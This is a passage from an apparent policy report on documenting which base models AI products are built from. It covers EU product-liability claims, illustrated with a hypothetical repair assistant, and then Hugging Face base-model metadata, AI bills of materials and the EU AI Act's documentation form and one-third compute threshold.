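Giving the weights away does not by itself exempt a company like A from liability. Supply can be commercial even if it is free, and uploading software to an open repository is exempt only if it isn't part of a commercial activity. A firm that publishes weights to attract paying customers would have trouble showing that its upload is non-commercial. Januschewsky expects a free tool on a company's website to fall outside the exemption, but is not certain.

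Model weights may not count as open-source software under the directive. According to a comparison by Interoperable Europe, the AI Act's exemption for open models requires developers to publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, while the liability directive refers only to source code. The directive's preamble also describes licences that let everyone freely run, change and distribute the software, so a licence with extra conditions for large companies, such as Kimi K2.5's, might not qualify.

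### A claim against a seller that names its base

Suppose that in 2027 Anna, a customer of D, photographs a gas boiler that keeps switching off. The assistant tells her to bypass a safety valve, and the escaping gas catches fire. Her injuries and the damage to her kitchen cost €60,000. The fault began in A-Chat, which A supplies commercially. D's documentation names "A-Chat 7B" and its release date.

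The new directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text had "after 9 December", which left products launched on 9 December under neither directive. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date.) If D used the March 2026 release, A could argue that its component still falls under the old directive, even though D's assistant falls under the new one. To keep the example simple, suppose D used a release from January 2027.

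Anna has to prove that she suffered damage, that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the damage. She has the saved conversation and the fire investigator's report, and she doesn't need to know anything about the base model. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a repair assistant that advises someone to bypass a gas safety valve clearly lacks it. A court would presume the defect if it found that the assistant had obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use. The directive gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. The court would also presume the causal link, because a fire is typical of the damage such a defect causes.

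D can try to rebut these presumptions or argue that Anna's own negligence contributed to the harm, but it can't defend itself by blaming A. It could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available. If someone had already published a report of A-Chat giving such advice, this defence would probably fail, whether or not D had read the report. Anna's lawyer can search for such a report because D named the model.

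Anna can also sue A. Her expert asks each model the same question 100 times, and the assistant gives the dangerous advice 61 times and A-Chat 58 times, which is good evidence against A. A can reply that the defect is in the assistant's design, because D chose a general chatbot for gas repairs and added no filter. This is a serious defence and might succeed. If the fault were in B-Vision 2 instead, Anna would have stronger evidence against the supplier, because D left the encoder unchanged.

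### The same claim against "an open-source base"

If D's documentation mentions only "an open-source base", Anna's case against D barely changes, since the conversation, the fire and the two presumptions are the same. But Anna doesn't know that A exists, and her lawyer can't look up A-Chat's known faults. Anna may also wrongly infer from the phrase that the supplier is exempt, when A is a commercial company.

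She can ask the court to order disclosure. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, D must hand over relevant evidence at its disposal. The court can protect trade secrets by restricting access to documents or hearings, but D can't refuse just because the name is confidential. If it refuses anyway, the court presumes that the assistant is defective, which makes D more likely to lose.

But disclosure has limits that favour A. It must be necessary and proportionate, and D could argue that Anna doesn't need the name of the base to win against D. The directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A lineage test might help Anna, because even if the result is too uncertain to prove that D used A-Chat, it could still make a claim against A plausible enough for a court to order disclosure.

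D may also have no record to disclose. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) that countries differ on what courts can order a defendant to produce. Denmark's draft law expressly lets courts order a defendant to compile existing information into a new document, which could include a list of reused models. Finland's draft lets courts order only how a party presents existing evidence.

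Another presumption can help Anna if technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure. She then has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. This helps her against D but doesn't identify anyone else she could sue.

An unnamed supplier remains open to a claim for longer. Anna has three years to sue, starting when she knows, or should reasonably know, of the damage, the defect and the identity of the company liable. Because A is unnamed, its three years begin only when she could have found out its name. However, her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market.

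### Recovering the money from the supplier

If D pays Anna the €60,000, it can try to recover the money from A under national law. D would have to show that A-Chat was already defective when A released it. To do so, it needs the original file, preferably with a hash, and tests from before and after fine-tuning. If D had downloaded a compressed copy from a repackager, A could argue that the compression caused the defect. D's public wording makes no difference to this dispute, so a company can be vague with its customers and still have a strong case against its supplier if it keeps good internal records.

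A's licence may be a bigger obstacle to D's claim against A. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 supply software "as is" and disclaim liability for damages, although Apache makes an exception where the law requires otherwise. These disclaimers don't affect Anna's claim, because the directive doesn't allow anyone to limit liability towards an injured person by contract. They may still block D's claim, depending on national contract law. D also had no chance to negotiate the terms if it just downloaded the weights.

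Under the directive, D loses the right to seek repayment from the component's maker if the maker was a micro or small enterprise (broadly, one with fewer than 50 staff) and D had agreed to waive that right. Germany's and Slovakia's draft laws left this rule out, according to Freeman and colleagues, and the German government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements. National law governs waivers with larger suppliers.

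| Situation | Who owes Anna compensation | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| D has good records and A's disclaimer is invalid | D and A | A, if D proves the fault was in A-Chat |
| D has good records but A's disclaimer is valid | D and A | D, if Anna collects from D |
| D can't tell which model it used | D; A too, but nobody can identify it | D |
| The base is free, open-source and non-commercial | D | D |
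| D is bankrupt and never named the base | D and A, but she can't collect from D or identify A | Anna, unless A's name comes out |

The failure in the last row is the most serious, because naming A-Chat would have given Anna a second company to sue. The administrator handling D's bankruptcy may have the records, but Anna would have to obtain them under national law.

### When the manufacturer is abroad or unknown

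If D were based outside the EU, Anna could also claim against the importer or D's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, she could claim against a fulfilment service provider, which is a company that provides at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch. These categories suit boxed appliances better than downloaded software.

If an injured person can't identify any liable company in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one or its own supplier. A distributor that names neither within a month becomes liable. The same applies to an online platform, such as an app store, if an average consumer would believe that the platform or a trader under its control was providing the product.

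These rules help someone find a company responsible for the finished product. They don't oblige D to tell Anna who supplied its base model, because D is an identifiable manufacturer, not a distributor. An American supplier would be even harder to pursue. The importer of a defective component is liable alongside a foreign maker, but if D downloaded the weights directly, there may be no importer other than D. Member states may choose to compensate victims through special schemes when nobody can be held liable.

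### How far member states have got

In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as the only countries that had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the new act on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes the act as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989. Austria finished consulting on its draft on 12 November, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December.

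If a country misses the deadline, Anna can't rely directly on the directive against D, because a directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

National versions of the directive also differ, although it is supposed to leave little room for variation. Finland's draft omits the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany and most of the other countries Freeman and colleagues compare keep it. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden word the "excessive difficulties" requirement less strictly, which might make it easier for claimants to obtain the presumption.

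### The missing AI Liability Directive

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims based on a company's fault easier, but withdrew it in 2025. It could have helped people whose losses fall outside the product rules, such as a job applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring system. Courts could also have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system before anyone sued. D's repair assistant is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so this power would not have helped Anna learn A's name.

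In Jahangir's interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among AI suppliers. Lawmakers disagree about whether to bring the rules back, as Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law, and courts have differed on whether software is a product. Under a widely used principle, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration caused the defect. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used Character.AI's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her claims to proceed against both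 Character.AI and Google, which she alleged was a component manufacturer. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google had supplied a defective component. The mother could name Google partly because its links with Character.AI's founders were public. American litigants can also demand documents from companies they haven't sued, which would make an unnamed base model easier to find than under the EU directive.

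## Hugging Face's base-model field and the AI bill of materials

Developers have two voluntary ways to record reused parts so that software can read them. One is to fill in the base-model field on a model's Hugging Face page. If D had published its assistant's weights there and filled in that field, Anna's lawyer could have identified company A in seconds. The other is an AI bill of materials, which can list datasets and file hashes as well as models.

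### What the field records

A model card on Hugging Face can begin with a short block of metadata. D would need two lines of it to name its parent model:

```
base_model: company-a/A-Chat-7B
base_model_relation: finetune
```

According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a model card's metadata can describe the model as a fine-tuned version, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy of its base model. If the developer doesn't specify the relationship, the site infers it. The site then shows the parent on the model's page and lets users list every model that names that parent as its base. Hugging Face also recommends that people who upload quantized copies link them to the original in this way.

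The first line points to one repository, which is close to step 4 on the five-step scale, but the standard entry has no hash.

The base-model field doesn't suit D's other two components. D could list B-Vision 2 as a second parent, but Hugging Face treats multiple parents as a sign of a merge, so it might label D's assistant a merge. This may be why one study lists the image encoder and language model in Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B as the parents of a merge. D can't link to its teacher, C-Pro, because C-Pro has no Hugging Face page, and the field has no distillation option even for open-weight teachers.

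Developers can fill in the field by hand, and many training libraries add metadata automatically when someone uploads a model. But developers don't have to publish a model card, according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*. Other people can suggest a missing entry, and Hugging Face once organised volunteers to do so. In *Add base_model metadata*, a Hugging Face employee who posts as davanstrien proposed the entry for someone else's model, and the change was merged. A similar proposal by another employee, nielsr, *Add metadata and improve model card*, had not yet been merged.

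Hugging Face's documentation doesn't describe any check that the named parent is correct. Some models list themselves as their parent, and *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a filter for them. *Spanner* compared the weights of models on the site and found several whose stated parents may be wrong.

A model's name can mislead too. Bin Adil and Aamir recall Llama3-V, a 2024 project whose name points to Meta's Llama 3, although its developers had copied much of it from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. But sometimes the developer's own record is better than one compiled by outside researchers. Researchers who compiled a list of related models to test lineage methods gave Qwen2.5-7B as the parent of one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. The model's card named a different parent, and *Spanner* found almost no similarity between the weights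 of the Nemotron model and those of Qwen2.5-7B.

### How many models name a parent

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found the base-model tag on 568,496 (29.6%) of the 1,922,385 models that Hugging Face listed on 8 August 2025. In data from six months later, *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* found a parent for 750,495 (29.4%) of 2,556,240 models, even though it also searched other metadata when the tag was missing.

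The links in the second study included 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 quantized copies and 14,455 merges. Adapters may be the largest group partly because their base models are better recorded, since an adapter's configuration file usually lists the base model it needs.

Bin Adil and Aamir attribute their figure, that more than 60% of models specify no parent, to the Model Atlas, a project to map how public models are related. But in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, which describes the project, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) use the 60% for models with no documentation at all. They report that fewer than 30% of models specify a parent, so more than 70% don't, which agrees with both of the later counts.

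The 60% figure has a third meaning in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), where it is the approximate share of models that had no card or had one with nothing useful about the model they were built from. The study examined more than 800,000 models and found that at least 36% had no card. Its researchers used Llama 3 to read the remaining cards and found nothing useful about the earlier model in about 35% of them. They also read 500 cards themselves and estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the immediate parent, while others gave only the original model at the root of the family. By this estimate, at most about a fifth of all models had a card that named their immediate parent.

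Estimates of the share of models without a model card also differ. Horwitz and colleagues put it at over 50% in one passage and over 60% in another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models, leaving 33% without one. Part of the difference may come from whether a nearly empty file counts as a card, since the shortest card in that paper's data has 11 characters.

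| Study | Models examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* | Over 800,000 | No card, or an uninformative one | About 60% |
| Horwitz and colleagues | Over 1.5 million | No documentation | Over 60% |
| Horwitz and colleagues | Over 1.5 million | Parent specified | Under 30% |
| Laufer and colleagues | 1.86 million | Any card | 67% |
| Jewitt and colleagues | 1,922,385 | Base-model tag | 29.6% |
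| *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* | 2,556,240 | Tag or other metadata naming a parent | 29.4% |

None of these figures shows how many developers hide their models' origins, because a developer whose model has no parent also leaves the field empty. Suppose 30 out of 100 models have the tag. If 40 of the 100 derive from other models, developers have named the parent for three-quarters of the derived models, but if 90 do, they have named it for only a third.

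A developer might also name the parent only in the text of the card. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (Podstawski, 2026) examined 2,055 derived models whose cards had lost their metadata. A simple program that collected the model names in the remaining text found the correct base for 54.3% of them. All of these models originally had a recorded parent, so their developers may have documented them better than most.

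Statistics that count every model equally also reveal little about the models people use. When Longpre and colleagues excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, they removed more than half of the site's 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of downloads. Even popular models can have incomplete entries. Hugging Face's metadata often lacked models' origins and other details, so the team had trained annotators record them for 2,875 of the most downloaded models.

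Researchers could estimate how much reuse goes unrecorded by taking a random sample of models without the tag, reading their cards and running a lineage test on each. Until someone does this, readers can't infer anything specific from an empty field. Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA on this principle, so it reports a conflict only when a developer has named a parent and the weights strongly contradict the claim.

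### Licence terms that disappear on the way

Later users also need the parent's name to know which licence to read. A's licence allows commercial use of A-Chat with attribution. Suppose D releases its assistant's weights under the MIT licence and leaves the base-model field empty. Another firm, E, that builds on D's model would see only the MIT label and have no reason to credit A. D generally can't waive A's conditions, so E could break them without knowing that D's model is based on A-Chat.

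Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of models with those of their declared parents. They found that licences tend to become more permissive from one generation to the next, although they had expected restrictions to persist. For example, models under Meta's Llama 3 licence tend to come earlier in a lineage than models under Apache 2.0. They say that such changes sometimes depart from the parent's terms. Their method shows the direction of change but doesn't measure how many developers broke a licence, and it can't cover models with no declared parent.

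Jewitt and colleagues looked for the documents that permissive licences require. The MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD licences let people reuse a work freely, but anyone who passes it on generally has to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. Of 4,077 models labelled with one of these licences, only 171 included the full text, and only 132 included both the text and a copyright notice. One model without the text is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which is used to compare sentences. The developers of the 907 applications in the study that used it therefore received no licence text to pass on.

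The audit also checked whether notices were kept from one stage to the next. Only 16 of 58 models kept the notice of a dataset they had used, and only 121 of 2,104 applications kept the notice of a model. The first sample is small because so few datasets had complete documents. The search ignored punctuation and capitals but otherwise required the notice's exact wording, so it would have missed a paraphrase. Jewitt and colleagues did not measure the step from a base model to a fine-tuned one. Losses there could be smaller, because both models are usually hosted on the same site, or just as large, because few base models have a notice to pass on. Losing a notice can also remove a clue to a model's ancestry, such as the notice in Huawei's files that names Alibaba's Qwen team.

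An earlier audit by many of the same researchers, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that in 35.5% of steps from a model to an application, developers removed restrictive terms by applying a permissive licence.

It is also unclear how far a licence's terms reach. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the 500 leading open-weight models had permissive licences and another 17.8% had custom licences that limit use. It notes that a model's "derivatives" could include its outputs and the student models trained on them, whereas software licences were written for modified and linked code. A developer who trained a model on the outputs of one with such limits might have to apply them to the new model, but no one would learn of this possible obligation from the base-model field.

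### What a bill of materials can hold

The two main formats for software bills of materials are SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both have added sections for AI.

In CycloneDX, a model is a component of the type "machine-learning-model". Its "pedigree" section can list ancestors, and its "hashes" section identifies the file. A model card section can point to training datasets, which are listed as separate components. SPDX records models and datasets as items with named relationships between them. D would record that its assistant is "descendantOf" A-Chat and "trainedOn" the repair answers, and it could attach a hash to each item under "verifiedUsing".

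Here is a short CycloneDX record for the repair assistant. It shortens the hashes to four characters and leaves out the connecting network and A's licence.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "D Repair Assistant",
      "version": "1.0",
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "5e1c..."}],
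      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "publisher": "Company A",
          "name": "A-Chat 7B",
          "version": "March 2026",
          "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "a07d..."}]
        }],
        "notes": "All weights fine-tuned on 44,000 repair answers"
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {"datasets": [{"ref": "repair-answers"}]}
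      }
    },
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "publisher": "Company B",
      "name": "B-Vision 2",
      "licenses": [{"license": {"id": "Apache-2.0"}}],
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "c93b..."}]
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "repair-answers",
      "name": "Repair answers",
      "description": "Written by Company C's C-Pro, 4-19 May 2026",
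      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "18f4..."}]
    }
  ]
}
```

This record reaches step 5 on the scale for A-Chat because it gives the exact version, a hash and a note of the changes. B-Vision 2 is even simpler to record because D left it unchanged and its hash matches that of B's file.

The teacher, C-Pro, is harder to record. It appears only in the dataset's description, where a person can read it but a program looking for models affected by C-Pro might miss it. Listing C-Pro as an ancestor would be misleading, because the assistant contains none of its weights. In CycloneDX, D could describe the exchange with C-Pro in an optional section for the steps that produced a component. SPDX is neater, because D can record that C-Pro "generates" the repair answers and that the assistant is "trainedOn" them. A program could follow those two links from C-Pro to the assistant, but it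 couldn't tell whether C-Pro wrote the answers or only corrected their spelling.

A partly retrained encoder is also difficult to record. Suppose D had frozen the first 20 layers of B-Vision 2 and retrained the last four. The file's hash would no longer match B's, just as if D had used a different encoder. CycloneDX can record patches to a component, but this feature is meant for source code, where a list of changed lines is readable. D could publish a separate hash for each layer, so that the 20 frozen ones still matched, but neither format has a convention for this. In practice D would explain the change in a note, which customers might not read.

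| Fact about the assistant | How well the formats express it |
|---|---|
| A-Chat 7B is the parent | Well, though the method of derivation goes in a note |
| B-Vision 2 is unchanged | Very well, through the hash |
| D trained on a saved set of answers | Well |
| C-Pro wrote the answers | Poorly in CycloneDX's main fields; indirectly in SPDX |
| D retrained part of an encoder | Poorly; only in a note |
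| Some of A's safety results no longer apply | Poorly; only in a note |

### Nearly 98,000 automatic records

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) tested how much of this information a program could automatically collect from Hugging Face. The study started with 2,942,466 models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. An OWASP tool then read each model's page, wrote a CycloneDX record and scored it out of 100.

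The average score was 54.31, and no record scored above 68.7. The tool gives up to 20 points each for required fields, general metadata and basic facts about the model, 30 for model card information and 10 for outside links, then deducts a penalty if important fields are missing. Every record earned all 20 points for required fields, such as the format's name and the record's serial number, which describe the record, not the model. Records averaged only about 6 of the 30 points for model card information.

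| Information | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Assessment of safety risks | 9.8% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |

Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. Almost all the records would have counted as complete under a rule that only required the field.

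The study's results include no field for a base model. Erfan and colleagues say that users need to know which base model a developer used, yet a record could apparently get a high score without naming one. Many of the 269 top-scoring records were for quantized copies of well-known models, where the base model is the most important fact to record.

The tool probably caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use on any of the 97,940 pages, although Hugging Face's guidance asks for one and many well-known cards have a section on it. Several other fields that were always empty, such as "autonomyType", have names from SPDX's AI section, so a CycloneDX record would not normally contain them. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may have affected the results. Their figures are therefore better evidence of what automatically generated records contain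 than of what developers have written.

### Signatures, required answers and checks by the platform

Records like these can only reorganize what a developer has already published. If D leaves its parent out of the model's page, the tool produces a valid file without a parent, and a buyer may trust that file more than the page because the file looks official. Erfan and colleagues warn users not to assume that a record is complete just because it exists. A common format still makes published facts much easier to search and shows which fields are empty.

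One response is to create and sign the record during training. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that does this and includes hashes of the files involved. A signature alone shows only who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since, so a record that omits A-Chat could still have a valid signature. Creating the record during training helps more, because software monitoring the run can record the starting weights when D loads them. But it would record C-Pro's answers only as a text file, and D would still have to state where they came from.

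Governments have concentrated on what a record should contain. In August 2025 CISA published a draft update of its minimum elements for software bills of materials. The additions included a hash and a licence for each component, and the stage at which the record was generated. The stage would let a buyer distinguish a record made during training from one that a tool compiled later from a web page. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies also published a shared vision for AI bills of materials in 2025, and members of the US Congress have called for an AI bill of materials. The CISA and G7 documents don't oblige a company like D to produce a record, and the CISA draft covers software in general, so it doesn't specify how to list a teacher model.

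Required fields would help most if developers had to choose between definite answers. Hugging Face could ask each developer to name a parent model, declare that training began from random weights, or decline to answer. This would remove the ambiguity of an empty field, and it would be easier to hold a developer accountable for a false declaration than for saying nothing. Both formats already allow something similar, since D can mark a list of components or relationships as complete or incomplete, and US guidance has asked authors to identify known gaps since 2021. Someone would still have to check the answers, because D could lie or type a placeholder, as the 211 meaningful descriptions show.

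Hugging Face is well placed to do that because it already stores the weights. *Spanner* can compare 1,000 language models with eight billion weights each with one another for about $30 of computing, or three cents per model, not counting downloads. At that rate, checking one model for each of the 568,496 tags would cost about $17,000. The real cost would differ because many of the models are not language models of that size, and adapters have too few weights of their own for this comparison. Still, cost alone is a weak reason not to try.

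False matches are a bigger concern, especially if the site displayed them publicly. If a model matched A-Chat at upload, Hugging Face could instead privately ask the developer whether A-Chat is its parent. An honest developer who had forgotten the field could fill it in with one click, and one whose model was unrelated could easily say so. For a teacher such as C-Pro, there would be no weights to compare, so the site could only ask the developer.

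## The EU's Model Documentation Form

Hugging Face can only invite developers to name the models theirs are derived from, but the EU has made some documentation compulsory. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can handle a wide range of tasks). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani) sets out the code's transparency rules and includes a Model Documentation Form for recording the relevant information.

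The form's "Model dependencies" field applies if a model is "the result of a modification or fine-tuning" of one or several general-purpose models "previously placed on the market". The developer must then "list the model name(s)", and the version if more than one has been on the market. If the field does not apply, the developer writes "N/A". A proper answer reaches step 4 on the five-step scale.

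The answer is meant for the AI Office (the Commission's supervisor for these models), national authorities, and downstream companies that build the model into their products. Developers should give it to downstream companies unprompted, but to the authorities only on request. The public doesn't receive it, though the code encourages developers to consider publishing it. Recipients must keep any trade secrets confidential. If company A completed a form for A-Chat, D would learn whether A-Chat had a parent of its own, but D's customers would not.

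D would also miss two useful details, a secure hash of the model and the main stages of its training. The *Model Documentation Form* has a field for each, but the answers are meant only for the authorities.

### Binding duties and a voluntary code

The AI Act itself is binding, and since 2 August 2025 its Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, information for downstream companies, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The Act's list of technical documentation has no separate item for base models, so the form's dependencies field goes further than the Act's wording. Still, a developer could hardly describe its training properly without mentioning a base model.

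The code is voluntary. Developers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Signing the code doesn't prove compliance, as Oliver and Bommasani note.

The Commission's first published list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it made no promise about the form. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Cursor were not on the list.

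Two exceptions cover many of the models that developers reuse. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 4 and o3, have until August 2027 to comply. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but not from the public summary. This exemption does not apply to the most capable class of models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", or to models whose developers charge for commercial use. If A-Chat qualifies for the exemption, A does not have to give D the form.

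### The one-third rule

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

If the original model took *b* operations and the modification took *m*, the condition is *m* > *b*/3, which means the modifier's share of the total, *m*/(*m* + *b*), exceeds a quarter.

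Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of Composer 2's total compute came from the base. Cursor's own share was then three-quarters, so *m* = 3*b*, nine times the threshold. If Robinson left out the compute for the earlier Kimi K2, the base's share would be nearer 40% and *m* would be 1.5*b*, still more than four times the threshold.

Company D is far below the one-third threshold. The Commission's guidelines approximate the compute used to train a language model as 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights, so company D can compare token counts. If A trained A-Chat on 10 trillion tokens, company D would have to fine-tune it on more than 3.3 trillion to cross the threshold. Its 44,000 answers, at 500 tokens each, come to 22 million tokens, about 1/150,000 of that amount.

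The Commission deliberately set the threshold high. Its *General FAQ* describes modifiers that become providers as exceptional cases, and the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications may currently qualify. An earlier draft had a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The Commission explains that a relative threshold treats large and small models equally, since the same modification takes more compute on a larger model.

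### What Cursor would owe

If Cursor is Composer 2's provider, its documentation needs to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary need to cover only the data it added. As an American company, it also needs an authorised representative in the EU. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to name the model that was modified and to appear by the day the new model reaches the EU market. If Cursor is the provider, it therefore had to name Kimi K2.5 at launch, regardless of what its agreement with Moonshot allowed.

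Cursor may have had further duties. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its weights for each token, and Moonshot trained it on about 30 trillion tokens, counting K2's training. That gives 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²), or about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. But a developer that starts from existing weights has to include the compute used to produce them. Composer 2's total would then be about 2.3 × 10²⁵, or 1.4 × 10²⁵ if Robinson's figure left out K2's training. At either total, Cursor would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and assess and reduce systemic risks. These estimates are rough because Cursor has published only the approximate share.

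Cursor could argue, perhaps successfully, that Composer 2 isn't a general-purpose model, in which case none of these duties would apply. The guidelines exclude models that are competent only at a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, and Aman Sanger said Composer 2 couldn't write poems. But the Commission counts code as text, and a programming agent has to follow many kinds of instructions.

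### When nobody knows the base's compute

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took to train, the Commission uses the general threshold for the original's class instead. The limit is then a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

This will often happen, because the form doesn't give downstream companies the training compute or the number of training tokens. The public summary gives only broad ranges for the amount of text, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. D knows that A-Chat has 7 billion weights, but from that range it could only estimate that A-Chat's training compute was between 4.2 × 10¹⁹ and 4.2 × 10²³ operations.

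The replacement threshold is usually stricter than the one based on a model's actual compute. A third of K2.5's estimated compute is 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, about 58 times the replacement threshold of a third of 10²³. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore cause companies that modify its model to take on duties, although most fine-tuning would still fall well below the lower threshold.

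### Compute as a measure of change

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and says its approach may change. Compute is a particularly poor proxy for safety. Qi and colleagues showed that even a short round of fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Yet a company could use a third of the original compute to train a model on more text of the same kind and change its behaviour very little.

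*General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, treats a significant change to a model as the test of whether the company that modified it becomes a provider, and the one-third threshold as a rule of thumb. On that reading, a company might become a provider by making a small modification that removes a model's refusals. The Commission's FAQ mentions only modifications above the threshold, so companies can't be sure which reading a regulator would follow.

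The rule also misses gradual change. Suppose three companies modify a model in turn, each adding 30% to the compute of the version it received. The last version has had about 2.2 times as much training compute as the original, but none of the three companies has crossed the threshold.

The figures are also hard to verify. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three policy groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute. Robinson's "quarter" is one such claim.

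### Three models on the form

The table shows how developers might complete the relevant fields for three models. Composer 2 reuses a language model and Naver's SEED 32B Think reuses an encoder. S-Tutor is an invented model whose developer started from random weights and later trained it on answers from C-Pro, company C's chatbot. None of the entries come from the companies' own filings.

| Field | Recipients | Composer 2 | SEED 32B Think | S-Tutor |
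|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model dependencies | Authorities and downstream companies | Kimi K2.5 | N/A, or arguably Qwen2.5-VL | N/A |
| Model architecture | Authorities and downstream companies | Mixture-of-experts language model | Language model with a vision encoder | Language model |
| Training process | Authorities only | Continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Naver's own language model; vision encoder trained further | Pre-training from random weights, then fine-tuning |
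| Data provenance | Authorities and downstream companies | Boxes for the types of data Cursor added | Boxes for the types of data Naver used | Box for synthetic data |
| How the developer obtained and selected data | Authorities only | Sources of the added data | Sources, and the Qwen model that rated documents | C-Pro, with the method used |

The dependencies field works well for Composer 2 but handles encoders badly. It covers only general-purpose models, and the Commission's indicator for those includes the ability to generate language, images or video. An encoder like B-Vision 2 only turns pictures into numbers, so a developer could reuse it and truthfully write "N/A". Naver took its encoder from Qwen2.5-VL, a larger model that generates text. One could argue that SEED 32B Think is partly a modification of that model, or that Naver modified only a component. Two developers could therefore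 reuse similar encoders and answer differently because one encoder came from a larger model.

The description of the architecture might mention an encoder, but its recommended length is 20 words, and a developer can describe an encoder's design without saying whose weights it contains. The Commission is stricter about compute. A developer has to include the compute used to produce any existing weights it built into its model, so the compute used for B-Vision 2 would count towards the model's total even if the form didn't name B-Vision 2.

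For S-Tutor, "N/A" is clearly correct, since the developer didn't modify C-Pro. C-Pro's name belongs in the description of how the developer obtained its data, which covers the models used to generate synthetic data. Only the authorities receive that description, so a school that built S-Tutor into its own software would see a ticked box for synthetic data but wouldn't learn about C-Pro from the form.

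### The public summary of training content

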